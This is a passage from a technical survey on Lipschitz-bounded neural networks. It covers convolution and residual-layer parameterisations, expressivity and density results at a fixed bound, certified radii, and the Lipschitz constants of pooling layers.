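For the averaging kernel $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ without an activation, the memory holds one number and $P$ is a single number $p$. Asking for a bound $\rho$ leads to the condition

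$$\big(p-\tfrac14\big)\big(\rho^2-p-\tfrac14\big)\ge\tfrac1{16},$$

with both factors positive. The smallest possible $\rho$ is 1, at $p=\tfrac12$. One small inequality thus certifies a bound of 1 for signals of every length. A signal of length three without padding has a constant of only about 0.87, but for long signals the constant approaches 1, so no smaller number would hold for all of them.

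To build the bound into the kernel, Pauli and colleagues first construct a $P$ that makes the upper left block of the inequality positive definite. That block, $F$, contains everything that doesn't involve the kernel. In one dimension this amounts to solving a Lyapunov equation, a standard linear equation from control theory. Its solution here is a finite sum, because the memory forgets every input after $r$ steps. After factoring $F=L_F^\top L_F$, the kernel follows from the same formula as before:

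$$(C\;\;D)=\sqrt2\,\Gamma^{-1}V^\top L_F .$$

Images need two memories, one for each direction, an arrangement called a Roesser model. Lyapunov equations for two-dimensional systems have no general solution, but in a convolution one memory can run without information from the other, so Pauli and colleagues solve for its part of $P$ first and then for the rest. Most of the kernel now appears in the equations for the memories and remains free. In a 3-by-3 kernel, two of the three rows are free parameters, and a formula based on the Cayley transform gives the third. Large values in the free rows shrink the gain matrix passed to the next layer, so that layer needs smaller weights. Pauli and colleagues prove that the resulting kernel always satisfies the inequality, but they don't claim that the construction can produce every such kernel, so the completeness result for fully connected layers doesn't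 automatically apply to convolutions.

After training, the layer is an ordinary convolution that standard software can run. Pauli and colleagues timed layers with random weights on a laptop. They varied the number of channels, the image size and the kernel size, and averaged over ten initialisations.

| | Sandwich convolution | LipKernel convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Circular | Zero padding of any kind |
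| Image size | Side length must be a power of 2 in the published code | No such restriction |
| Strides (moving the kernel several pixels at a time) | Imitates a stride of 2 | Direct |
| Form after training | Fourier transforms, or a kernel as large as the image | Ordinary small kernel |
| Time per evaluation | About 10 milliseconds to over 10 seconds | Under 1 millisecond to about 100 milliseconds |

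Orthogonal convolutions in the Fourier domain were about as slow as sandwich convolutions, and kernel size had little effect on the speed of any method. Pauli and colleagues describe the speed gap in control terms, as the difference between a controller that updates 100 times a second and one that updates once every ten seconds.

The LipKernel paper lists matrix inverses among the computations needed to evaluate a sandwich layer. Those inverses depend only on the weights, so an implementation could compute them once after training and store them. If the timed code recomputed them for every image, storing them would narrow the speed gap, though the layer would still need the Fourier transforms. LipKernel has no such advantage during training, when it also needs inverses, along with several matrix factorisations per layer.

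The state-space form also accommodates pooling layers.

### Residual layers

The sum rule can give a loose bound for residual blocks. If the inner part has Lipschitz constant 2, the rule bounds the whole block's constant by 1 + 2 = 3, where the 1 comes from the skip connection. The true constant can be much lower, because a change in the inner part's output may cancel some of the change in the input instead of adding to it.

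The convex potential layer (CPL), which Meunier and co-workers proposed in 2022, makes sure that it does:

$$h(x)=x-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W\phi(W^\top x+b).$$

The convex potential layer maps $x$ to $x-2W\phi(W^\top x+b)/\|W\|_2^2$, where the activation $\phi$ has slopes between 0 and 1. Its Jacobian is $I-2WDW^\top/\|W\|_2^2$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ contains those slopes. The eigenvalues of $WDW^\top$ lie between 0 and $\|W\|_2^2$, so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. Since the Jacobian is symmetric, its norm is at most 1. The layer is named after the convex function whose gradient is $W\phi(W^\top x+b)$. It takes one step of gradient descent on that function, and a step of this size never moves two points further apart.

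A single large direction in $W$ weakens the layer everywhere else. With $W=\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$, the first entry of the Jacobian ranges from −1 to 1, but the second stays between 0.9998 and 1, so the layer hardly changes the second input. Araujo, Havens and co-workers correct this in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023). Their SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) replaces the number $\|W\|_2^2$ with a diagonal matrix $T$:

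$$h(x)=x-2WT^{-1}\phi(W^\top x+b),\qquad T\succeq W^\top W .$$

The same argument shows that the constant is at most 1. To guarantee the condition on $T$, they use

$$T_{ii}=\sum_j\big|(W^\top W)_{ij}\big|\,\frac{q_j}{q_i},$$

where the $q_i$ are positive numbers that the network also learns. Each diagonal entry is then large enough to outweigh the other entries in its row, which forces $T-W^\top W$ to be positive semidefinite. In the example, $T=\mathrm{diag}(100,\,0.01)$ and both entries of the Jacobian range from −1 to 1. LipKernel uses the same argument at one point in its two-dimensional construction.

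Because the layer adds its output to its input, the two must have the same width. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) uses SLL in networks that describe a shape by the distance from each point to the shape's surface. The networks pad the input coordinates with zeros to match the layers' width. A final affine layer, with its weight vector scaled to norm 1, produces the distance.

SLL accounts for the coupling between the two matrices inside a block, but it bounds each block separately, and the blocks share no gain matrices. Each block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so a chain of blocks does too. Araujo and colleagues show that SLL, CPL, orthogonal layers and layers divided by their spectral norm can all be derived from one semidefinite condition. They leave extending the condition to several layers to future work.

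Scaling the input and output of an SLL block gives it a bound other than 1. Wang and Manchester show that this doesn't cover every residual layer that satisfies the semidefinite condition. Their counterexample has a bound of 1.001 and a hidden neuron with an incoming weight of 0 and an outgoing weight of 1. That neuron only adds a constant, which a bias could also supply. The example therefore proves that scaled SLL blocks exclude some valid weights, but it doesn't show that this excludes functions that matter in practice.

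### Residual blocks with several inner layers

*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to residual blocks of any depth. Each block computes $Ax+Bw_n$, where $w_1=\phi(C_1x+b_1)$ and each later inner layer computes $w_j=\phi(C_jw_{j-1}+b_j)$. The matrix $A$ forms the skip path straight from input to output.

In the matrix inequality for a plain chain of layers, only neighbouring blocks interact. The skip path adds an interaction between the first block and the last. To handle it, Juston and colleagues factor the matrix into a lower triangular matrix, a block-diagonal matrix and the transpose of the triangular one, which is the $LDL^\top$ decomposition in the title. The whole matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when every diagonal block is. With $\Lambda=I$ and slopes between 0 and 1, all the blocks but the last are

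$$E_1=\rho^2I-A^\top A,\qquad E_{j+1}=2I-C_jE_j^{-1}C_j^\top .$$

From $E_2$ on, this is the recursion for the gain matrices with $\Lambda=I$. To keep the blocks positive, the method computes each weight matrix from a free matrix $G$ using the expression $G(\alpha I+G^\top G)^{-1/2}$ with $\alpha>0$. The norm of this expression is below 1 because each singular value $s$ of $G$ becomes $s/\sqrt{\alpha+s^2}$. The method can replace the matrix square root with a Cholesky factorisation, which takes about an eighth of the operations.

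The printed derivation contains an error in the last block. The skip path and the last inner layer both contribute to the triangular factor there, and squaring their sum should produce a cross term, which the formula omits. A block made of single numbers shows the consequence:

$$f(x)=0.6x+0.6\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(0.8x)\big).$$

Here $E_1=0.64$ and $E_2=1$. At $\rho=1$, the formula limits the last weight to about 0.69, so it permits 0.6. But for positive $x$ the slope is $0.6+0.48=1.08$, which exceeds the intended bound of 1. Certificates for the residual version are therefore unreliable unless the missing term is restored or a separate method checks the trained weights. The version without a skip path has $A=0$, so the cross term vanishes and the guarantee holds.

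Juston and colleagues also claim that their parameterisation covers the same weights as the semidefinite program, apart from degenerate cases. But it fixes $\Lambda=I$, which contradicts this claim. For a single hidden neuron at $\rho=1$, fixing $\Lambda=I$ requires $w_1^2+w_2^2\le2$, which rules out $0.1\tanh(10x)$, a function whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The restriction is less limiting with ReLU, because rescaling the hidden neurons can turn any admissible $\Lambda$ into the identity without changing the function. Sandwich layers don't have this restriction, since $\Gamma$ is free.

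The same work extends the method to convolutions with circular padding. It also sketches a version for U-Nets, which are image networks with several skip paths between a contracting half and an expanding half, but leaves the inequalities for U-Nets to a later paper.

### Networks with feedback

Direct parameterisation is older than the sandwich layer. Wang and Manchester trace it to 2020 work on equilibrium networks, in which the hidden vector $z$ satisfies $z=\phi(Wz+W_{\text{in}}x+b)$. An ordinary deep network is the special case in which $W$ contains the weights from each layer to the next and zeros everywhere else.

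Without that pattern of zeros, one could choose any $N$, set the matrix in the inequality equal to $NN^\top$, which is always positive semidefinite, and read off weights that satisfy the inequality. For a deep network, however, most blocks of $NN^\top$ have to be zero, and the blocks on the diagonal have to be diagonal matrices. Wang and Manchester meet both requirements. They need the Cayley transform for the second, because it gives matrices $U$ and $V$ with $U^\top U+V^\top V=I$, which makes each diagonal block a multiple of $\Gamma^2$.

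Recurrent equilibrium networks (2023) extend the idea to models that process sequences and keep a state over time. Wang and Manchester report that these earlier parameterisations don't scale to large deep networks, where the total number of hidden neurons is much larger than the number in any single layer.

A built-in bound can also guarantee properties other than robustness. Pauli and colleagues point out that if a network $g$ has as many outputs as inputs and a Lipschitz bound below $\mu$, then $f(x)=\mu x+g(x)$ is strongly monotone. For two different inputs $x$ and $y$,

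$$(x-y)^\top\big(f(x)-f(y)\big)\ge(\mu-\rho)\,\|x-y\|_2^2>0 ,$$

where $\rho$ is the bound on $g$. No two inputs can then give the same output, so the network loses no information about its input.

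## What a network can represent at a fixed bound

A network's expressivity at a prescribed bound $\rho$ is the set of functions it can compute, with some choice of weights, while the method's certificate stays at or below $\rho$. The number and width of layers and the activation function are held fixed. Two networks of the same shape can therefore differ in expressivity if one has to meet the product bound and the other the matrix inequalities. Greater expressivity does not guarantee greater accuracy, because a larger set contains more bad functions as well as more good ones, and gradient descent may not find the good ones.

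### The inclusion

As noted earlier, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1 satisfy the inequalities at $\rho=1$ with $X_k=\Lambda_k=I$. To prove this for a hidden layer, one has to show that

$$\begin{pmatrix}I&-W_k^\top\\-W_k&I\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

For a vector with parts $a$ and $b$, the quadratic form is

$$\|a\|_2^2-2\,b^\top W_ka+\|b\|_2^2\;\ge\;(\|a\|_2-\|b\|_2)^2\;\ge\;0,$$

because $b^\top W_ka$ is at most $\|a\|_2\|b\|_2$. The last layer needs $I-W_L^\top W_L\succeq0$, which is the same as $\|W_L\|_2\le1$. So the matrix inequalities admit every network that the layer-wise norm constraint admits. For another $\rho$, let the last matrix have norm up to $\rho$ and use $\rho^2I$ in place of $I$.

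A ReLU network can represent the same functions whether the constraint limits each matrix's norm or only the product of the norms. One can divide each matrix by its norm, adjust the biases, and multiply the last matrix by the product of all the norms without changing the function.

The inclusion is strict for functions as well as for weights, as the absolute value shows. Write $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, with

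$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. Now take $\rho=1$, $\Lambda=I$ and

$$X_1=W_2^\top W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last-layer condition holds with equality, and the matrix for the hidden layer is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1\\-1&1&-1\\1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its quadratic form is $(a-b+c)^2$, which is never negative, so the inequalities certify a bound of 1. The gain matrix accounts for the partial cancellation between the two neurons' changes, as it does in the cosine network, whose weights differ only in sign.

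A network with one hidden layer can't compute $|x|$ with a product of layer norms below 2, however wide the layer is. A neuron with incoming weight $w_i$ and outgoing weight $u_i$ changes the slope of the output by $|w_iu_i|$ at the point where it switches on or off. The slope of $|x|$ jumps by 2 at zero, so $\sum_i|w_iu_i|$ must be at least 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the two layers' norms is at least as large as this sum.

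Stacking absolute values makes the difference much larger. Each absolute value folds the line at zero, and a constant is subtracted before the next fold. With suitable constants, $m$ folds give a sawtooth of $2^m$ straight pieces whose slopes alternate between 1 and −1. Each fold takes one hidden layer of two neurons, and the matrix between two folds is $W_1W_2$, which has norm 2. The product bound is therefore $2^m$, or 1,024 for ten folds, but using the same $X_1$ and $\Lambda$ at every layer certifies a bound of 1 for any $m$.

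### The limit when length means the largest entry

Huster and colleagues asked how low the product bound can go for a given function when the ReLU network can have any depth and width. They measured the length of a vector by its largest absolute entry, so the norm of a weight matrix, written $\|W\|_\infty$, is its largest row sum of absolute values. This choice doesn't change the Lipschitz constant of a function of one variable, because a single number has the same length under this measure as under the Euclidean one.

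The argument uses a quantity called intrinsic variability. Along a straight line through the input space, a neuron's variability is the sum of the absolute changes in its output's slope, plus the absolute slopes at the two far ends. A linear function with slope $w$ has variability $2|w|$. The variability of a weighted sum of functions is at most the sum of their variabilities, weighted by the absolute values of the weights, so a layer multiplies the largest variability by at most $\|W\|_\infty$. ReLU never increases variability. For example, applying ReLU to the function $t$ changes a constant slope of 1 into a slope that jumps from 0 to 1, and the variability is 2 in both cases. Along a line of unit speed, a network whose product bound is $k$ therefore has variability at most $2k$.

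The absolute value has a score of $2+1+1=4$, so $k$ is at least 2. The sawtooth with $2^m$ pieces has a score of $2^{m+1}$, so $k$ is at least $2^m$, and the folding network attains this minimum. In this norm, every ReLU network that computes the sawtooth has a product bound at least $2^m$ times too high.

The limit applies to approximating the sawtooth as well as to computing it exactly. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions Using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a sequence of networks converges uniformly and every network obeys the limit on total change in slope, the function they approach obeys it too. Some functions with Lipschitz constant 1 therefore cannot be approximated arbitrarily closely by ReLU networks whose matrices all satisfy $\|W\|_\infty\le1$.

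Huster and colleagues also trained an MNIST classifier with 500 hidden neurons, penalising the worst case over all switch patterns instead of the product of the layer bounds. This kind of bound certifies a Lipschitz bound of 1 for $|x|$. Along one line through the input space, the trained network's intrinsic variability exceeded $2k$, where $k$ was its certified bound, so no network with a product bound of $k$ could have computed the same function.

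### The limit in the Euclidean norm

Huster and colleagues' limit doesn't extend to the spectral norm. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved a different result for Euclidean length. Suppose a network has one output, every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1, and every activation acts on each entry separately, never decreases and has Lipschitz constant 1. If the network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear.

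The proof follows the gradient backwards from the output. The gradient starts as the row $W_L$, and each earlier layer multiplies it by its activation slopes and then by its weight matrix. No step can lengthen the gradient, so if its length is 1 at the input, it must be 1 at every step. An activation slope below 1 shortens the vector unless the corresponding entry is zero. Every neuron that affects the output must therefore have slope 1 almost everywhere, so the function is affine.

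Neumayer and colleagues prove a sharper version for activations such as ReLU, which have slope 1 on a single interval and a smaller absolute slope elsewhere. Under the same norm constraint, at most one of the network's linear pieces can have full slope (1 or −1). The proof is by induction on the number of layers. Suppose the layers after the first activation together have at most one piece of full slope, with gradient $v$. For the whole network to reach full slope, the first layer's output must lie in that piece, and every neuron with $v_i\ne0$ must have slope 1. These conditions fix a single affine function, so the whole network also has at most one such piece. The absolute value and a triangular hat function each have two pieces of full slope, so no such network can compute either exactly.

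Both proofs require each matrix to have norm at most 1. The whole-network constraint drops this requirement and keeps the ordinary activations. In the network for $|x|$, the backward vector starts as $(1,\,1)$, with length $\sqrt2$. For positive $x$ the second neuron is off, so the vector becomes $(1,\,0)$ and its length falls to 1. The extra length in $W_2$ makes up for the length lost when the neuron is off. The inequalities allow this extra length because the two neurons' contributions to the slope have opposite signs. The theorem does not apply to sorting activations either, because they do not act on each entry separately.

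### Depth as a substitute

Anil and colleagues' theorem rules out computing $|x|$ exactly, but a deep enough network under the layer-wise spectral constraint can approximate it arbitrarily closely on any bounded interval.

To see how, place the input on a line in the plane, so that positive inputs lie on a ray to the right and negative inputs on a ray to the left. Rotate the plane so that one coordinate is slightly negative along the left ray and positive along the right ray, then apply ReLU to that coordinate. If the two rays are not yet aligned, this turns the left ray by a small angle $\theta$ towards the right one and shortens it by a factor of $\cos\theta$. The right ray stays as it is. A large bias keeps the other coordinate positive, so that ReLU doesn't change it apart from the shift, which the next layer subtracts. All the matrices have norm 1. After $N$ such layers with $\theta=180^\circ/N$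 the two rays coincide, and the network computes

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x&x\ge0,\\[2pt]\cos^N(180^\circ/N)\,|x|&x<0.\end{cases}$$

The factor on the left is 0.61 with 10 layers, 0.95 with 100, and 0.995 with 1,000. Only the right half has full slope, as Neumayer and colleagues' result requires.

In the Euclidean norm, the layer-wise constraint requires more depth, but in the largest-entry norm no amount of depth removes the factor of 2. Under the whole-network constraint, a network with one hidden layer of two neurons makes no error. Gradient descent may also fail to find the delicate deep construction needed under the layer-wise constraint. Anil and colleagues observed that the activations of norm-constrained ReLU networks stay positive most of the time during training, which preserves the gradient's length but makes the network nearly linear.

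### Approximating every function with constant 1

One question about large networks is whether a family of them is dense in the 1-Lipschitz functions. A family is dense if, for every function with Lipschitz constant at most 1 on a closed, bounded region and every positive tolerance, some network in the family stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere on the region.

ReLU networks constrained only to have a true Lipschitz constant of at most 1 are dense in the set of functions that meet the same bound. *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (2020) shrinks the target function slightly, smooths it, and then approximates both the smooth function and its first derivatives. When the derivatives are close enough, the network's constant is at most 1. Neumayer and colleagues instead use maxima and minima of affine functions to build a function that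 passes through any given data points with the smallest possible constant. They note that the result has limited practical relevance because computing a network's constant, and hence checking that it meets the bound, is NP-hard.

More useful theorems cover families of networks in which limits on the weights guarantee the bound. Anil and colleagues proved one for sorting activations. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves two for residual networks built from the convex potential layers described earlier. If $W$ has norm 1, such a layer can subtract $2W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x+b)$ from its input $x$, which is enough to sort two numbers. With $W=(-1,\,1)^\top/\sqrt2$ and no bias, the first entry becomes $x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$, which is the larger of the two, and the second becomes the smaller. Every piecewise affine function is a maximum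 of minima of affine functions, so a chain of sorting steps can compute it. Piecewise affine functions with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate any function with constant 1 as closely as desired, so these residual networks can too.

In Murari and colleagues' first theorem, the network begins with an affine map $Q$ that computes all the affine pieces. With $n$ pieces of slope 1, the norm of $Q$ can be as large as $\sqrt n$, and the theorem puts no limit on it. The whole network has Lipschitz constant 1, but one can't tell this from the weights. In practice people constrain $Q$ to norm 1, but Murari and colleagues say their theory doesn't show density for networks with this constraint. They suggest leaving $Q$ free and penalising steep gradients during training, which no longer guarantees the Lipschitz bound.

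Their second theorem restores it, with a width of only $d+3$ for $d$ inputs. The hidden state contains a copy of the input and three numbers, including a running maximum and a running minimum. Between the sorting steps, constrained affine maps use the copy to compute one new affine piece at a time. The constraints keep the change in each of the four parts of the state to at most the length of the input change. A single affine map can still have a Euclidean Lipschitz constant above 1, for example when it copies a number into a second position, but the network as a whole does not.

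Both theorems apply to networks with one output, whereas a classifier usually outputs one score per class. For several outputs, Murari and colleagues prove that networks of the first type can approximate any target whose Lipschitz constant is 1, but the approximating networks may have a constant above 1.

None of these density theorems covers networks certified by the matrix inequalities. The proof that uses separate limits on parts of the hidden state doesn't transfer directly, because gain matrices describe ellipsoids. Suppose we know only that two numbers inside a network each change by at most 1. The possible changes fill a square, and every ellipse centered at the origin that contains this square extends to at least $\sqrt2$ along one of the two axes. If a later layer passes on the larger of the two numbers, the certificate has to allow for a change of $\sqrt2$, although the true maximum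 is 1. Knowing more about how the two numbers change together can remove this excess, but a general density proof would have to establish this at every step.

On bounded inputs, the whole-network ReLU set contains every network built from sorted pairs and matrices of spectral norm at most 1, provided that the ReLU network has enough neurons. Neumayer and colleagues show that sorting two numbers amounts to a rotation or reflection, an absolute value on one entry, and another rotation or reflection. A pair of ReLU neurons computes the absolute value at a certified bound of 1, and a neuron with a large bias passes the other entry through unchanged. It isn't known whether the family of sorting networks is dense. Anil and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle this because it limits the row sums of the later matrices instead of their spectral norms. In 2023, Neumayer and colleagues wrote that the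 question for other norms was very challenging and didn't have even partial answers.

### Smooth functions at a larger budget

Density theorems of this kind keep the network's Lipschitz bound equal to the target's own constant. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows a larger bound, as long as it does not grow as the approximation improves.

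The usual approximation of $x^2$ subtracts increasingly fine sawtooth functions from $x$, and it does not keep the product of the layer bounds fixed. Each refinement composes the network with another block, which multiplies the product by $6\sqrt2\approx8.5$. After ten refinements, the error is below one millionth, but the product is about two billion. Shi and colleagues scale each sawtooth down to slope 1, so that only a fixed factor remains in the bound.

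Shi and colleagues also replace the spectral norm with a refined version. Two neurons whose weights and biases are exact negatives of each other can never both be on, so each layer's refined norm is the largest norm among submatrices that leave out one member of every such pair. For $|x|$, the product of the refined norms is 1. It is still 1 for $m$ composed copies of the hat-shaped function $\tfrac12-|x-\tfrac12|$, for which the product of the ordinary spectral norms is $2^m$.

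The refined product uses biases, which the matrix inequalities ignore. For the identity function written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, it gives a bound of 1, while the inequalities give 2 because they allow both neurons to be on at once. But the refinement requires an exact match. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-0.01)$, it gives 2 even though the two neurons are still never on together, while the inequalities certify 1.

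The main theorem of Shi and colleagues covers functions on the unit cube with $d$ inputs and smoothness $s$, which is roughly the number of bounded derivatives. If $s>d/2+1$, ReLU networks with fixed width, fixed refined product and depth of order $D\log D$ can approximate such a function with an error of order $D^{-s/d}$. The condition on $s$ is demanding when there are many inputs. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 inputs, so the function would need more than 1,500 bounded derivatives.

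The fixed bound can also be enormous. For one group of terms in the approximation, the proof's constant is about 138 with one input and more than $e^{10^{11}}$ with two. These constants are by-products of the proof, and much smaller ones may suffice. The theorem shows that accuracy can improve without the bound growing, but certificates computed from these constants would be too loose to be useful even for two inputs.

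### Whether a larger set makes a better model

Pauli and colleagues call their parameterisation more expressive than spectral bounds or orthogonal layers. The inclusion supports this claim for the matrix inequalities when both methods use the same architecture and activation. It doesn't show how a whole-network ReLU model compares with a layer-wise model that is deeper or uses sorting activations. A formula that produces only some of the weights satisfying the inequalities may also lose part of the advantage. Pauli and colleagues describe the inequalities as covering a large subset of the networks that meet the bound.

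For classification, a Lipschitz bound doesn't restrict accuracy at all. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) starts with an ordinary network $g$ whose Lipschitz constant is $L$. The network $g/L$ has constant 1 and ranks the classes in the same order at every input, so it has the same accuracy and the same perturbations fool it. For ReLU networks, dividing every weight matrix by its norm and adjusting the biases also brings the product bound to 1 without changing the predicted labels. A ReLU architecture can therefore produce all of its decision boundaries even under the layer-wise constraint, which is the strictest of these constraints.

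Béthune and colleagues also prove that if two classes are at least some positive distance apart, a network with a guaranteed constant of 1 can separate them without error. The theorem uses sorting activations, so the inclusion for ReLU networks doesn't apply to it. They trained a network with such activations and orthogonal matrices to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with randomized labels. Another of their networks learned the outline of a snowflake curve with very sharp corners. Neither result is evidence about accuracy on new data, but both show that a constant of 1 doesn't prevent a complicated boundary.

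Scaling doesn't change the labels, but it shrinks the scores, and a certified radius depends on the scores. Consider a classifier with a single output $f$ that assigns the class by the sign of $f$. If the certified bound is 1, the certified radius at $x$ is $|f(x)|$. Let one class be the inputs between −1 and 1, and the other everything outside. The ideal function is $|x|-1$, whose absolute value is the distance to the boundary. A whole-network ReLU model with one hidden layer can compute this function, so it certifies a radius of 1 at $x=0$. A layer-wise model with one hidden layer can also classify every input correctly, but it certifies a radius of at most ½ at $x=0$. Its slope can change by at most 1 in total, and the slope must change by at least $2r$ for $f$ to fall from zero at −1 to $-r$ at 0 and return to zero at 1.

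Béthune and colleagues show that, among the classifiers with the highest accuracy, the signed distance to the ideal boundary has the largest certificates, and that these certificates are exact. The gradient of this function has length 1 almost everywhere. Anil and colleagues prove that a ReLU network under the layer-wise constraint can compute such a function only if it is linear. The constraint therefore excludes the functions with the best certificates unless the boundary is flat, although a deep network may come close to them.

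Huster and colleagues estimated how much certificates could improve. If every two examples from different classes are more than a distance $c$ apart, some function with Lipschitz constant $2/c$ classifies them all correctly and certifies each one up to a radius of $c/2$. On MNIST, 95% of the images are at least 4.06 from the nearest image of another class, and on CIFAR-10 the distance is 4.58. Radii of about 2.0 and 2.3 are thus possible for most of these images, though the function in the proof memorises the examples and would probably do badly on new ones. The networks they trained with a penalty on the product bound certified much less, even on their own training images, and adding neurons or training longer barely helped. They took this as a sign that the networks underfitted and needed more expressive power. Some of the penalties were also hard to train with, and this could have contributed.

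In regression the output is the prediction, so one can't rescale it freely. Béthune and colleagues concede that a Lipschitz constant of 1 clearly limits expressivity there. The choice of certificate can add to that limit, as fitting $|x|$ between −1 and 1 shows. With one hidden layer and a product bound of 1, the best possible fit is $\tfrac12|x|+\tfrac14$, which is wrong by ¼ at −1, 0 and 1. The whole-network constraint permits an exact fit at the same bound. A designer could instead raise the permitted product to 2, but the trained network would then be guaranteed only a constant of at most 2, twice that of $|x|$.

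Poor accuracy under a Lipschitz constraint can also come from the loss function. Béthune and colleagues point out that larger scores keep lowering cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, but a network with constant 1 can't produce them. Multiplying the scores by a larger fixed factor inside the loss lets the same network fit the training data more closely. With this factor tuned, a small convolutional network with constant 1 reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. If two constrained methods use the same factor, and it suits one better, the resulting difference in accuracy is weak evidence of which functions each can represent.

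## Pooling layers under a Lipschitz bound

Many image classifiers use pooling layers to shrink the image, so that later layers have fewer positions to process. A pooling layer replaces each small window of values with a single number. It has no weights to train, but it has a Lipschitz constant, which can be above or below 1. The type of pooling also affects which gain matrices a certificate for the whole network can use. Average pooling works with every gain matrix, while the published methods for max pooling need a diagonal one.

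### The constants of average and max pooling

Average pooling and max pooling both treat each channel separately. A window of $k\times k$ entries moves across the channel in steps of a fixed size, called the stride. At each position, average pooling outputs the mean of the window and max pooling outputs its largest entry. If the stride equals $k$, the windows don't overlap. For example, 2×2 windows at stride 2 turn a 32×32 channel into a 16×16 one.

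Suppose the $n$ entries of a window change by $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change in their mean satisfies

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_j\delta_j\Big)^2\le\frac1n\sum_j\delta_j^2 .$$

If the windows don't overlap, summing this bound over all of them counts each entry once, so the squared length of the output change is at most $1/n$ times that of the input change. For $k\times k$ windows, $n=k^2$, so the Lipschitz constant is $1/k$. A change that is the same at every entry reaches this value. For a one-dimensional signal with windows of $\ell$ entries, the constant is $1/\sqrt\ell$.

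For max pooling, let $a$ and $b$ be the contents of one window for two different inputs, and let $a_i$ be the largest entry of $a$. Then $a_i\le b_i+|a_i-b_i|$, which is at most $\max_j b_j+\max_j|a_j-b_j|$. The same holds with $a$ and $b$ swapped, so

$$\big|\max_j a_j-\max_j b_j\big|\le\max_j|a_j-b_j|\le\|a-b\|_2 .$$

When the windows don't overlap, the Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1. Raising the largest entry of one window changes the output by as much as the input, so the constant is exactly 1.

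If windows overlap, the sum counts an entry once for every window that contains it. When no entry lies in more than $m$ windows, max pooling has a constant of at most $\sqrt m$. If some entry lies in exactly $m$ windows, raising it in an all-zero image raises $m$ outputs by the same amount, so the constant is exactly $\sqrt m$. With 3×3 windows at stride 2, neighbouring windows share a row or column of pixels, and some pixels lie in four windows, so the constant is 2. Average pooling over the same windows still shrinks every change, with a constant of about 0.56 for large images.

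### Effects on the product bound

Each pooling layer multiplies the product bound by its Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) mentions AlexNet as a network with overlapping pooling windows. AlexNet has three max-pooling layers with 3×3 windows at stride 2, which together multiply the bound by 8.

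Few input changes can double in length at all three layers. With these windows, each 2×2 block of pixels has one pixel that lies in four windows, two that lie in two and one that lies in only one. Max pooling can double the length of a change only if the change is confined to pixels that lie in four windows. A change spread evenly over all pixels grows in length by at most a factor of $\sqrt{9/4} = 1.5$, because each pixel lies in $9/4$ windows on average. A bound could use the separate counts, but it would have to weight pixels by position, whereas the preceding convolution applies the same filters at every position.

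Two layers of 2×2 average pooling multiply the product bound by $\tfrac14$. If every other layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, any change to the input changes the output by at most a quarter as much. Using a bound of 1 would then give certified radii at most a quarter as large as the product bound allows.

The designer can avoid this by allowing the other layers more. Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley transform and the controllability Gramian*, compute the bound for the whole network as

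$$\rho=\tilde\rho\,\mu_1\mu_2\cdots ,$$

where $\tilde\rho$ is the bound imposed on everything except average pooling and the $\mu_s$ are the constants of the average-pooling layers. To get $\rho=1$ with two 2×2 layers, one sets $\tilde\rho=4$.

### Substitutes for pooling

The pooling layer can also include the correction. Scaled average pooling multiplies the mean of a $k\times k$ window by $k$, which brings the Lipschitz constant to 1. Backpropagation through the layer also preserves the gradient's length, because each output is the dot product of its own window with a vector of length 1. The layer still discards differences between pixels in the same window.

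Norm pooling outputs the Euclidean norm of each window. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 when the windows don't overlap, because the norms of two vectors never differ by more than the distance between them. It preserves the norm of the whole signal but discards the signs of the entries and their positions within each window.

Another option is to rearrange the pixels. The four pixels of each 2×2 block move into four channels at one position, so an image with 32×32 pixels and 3 channels becomes one with 16×16 pixels and 12 channels. This only reorders the values, so it preserves the distance between any two inputs. But the number of values stays the same, so the next layer has to reduce it.

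For a window with the entries 4, 2, 2 and 1, which has length 5, the operations give:

| Operation | Constant without overlap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | ½ | 2.25 |
| Scaled average pooling | 1 | 4.5 |
| Max pooling | 1 | 4 |
| Norm pooling | 1 | 5 |
| Rearranging into channels | 1 | 4, 2, 2, 1 in four channels |

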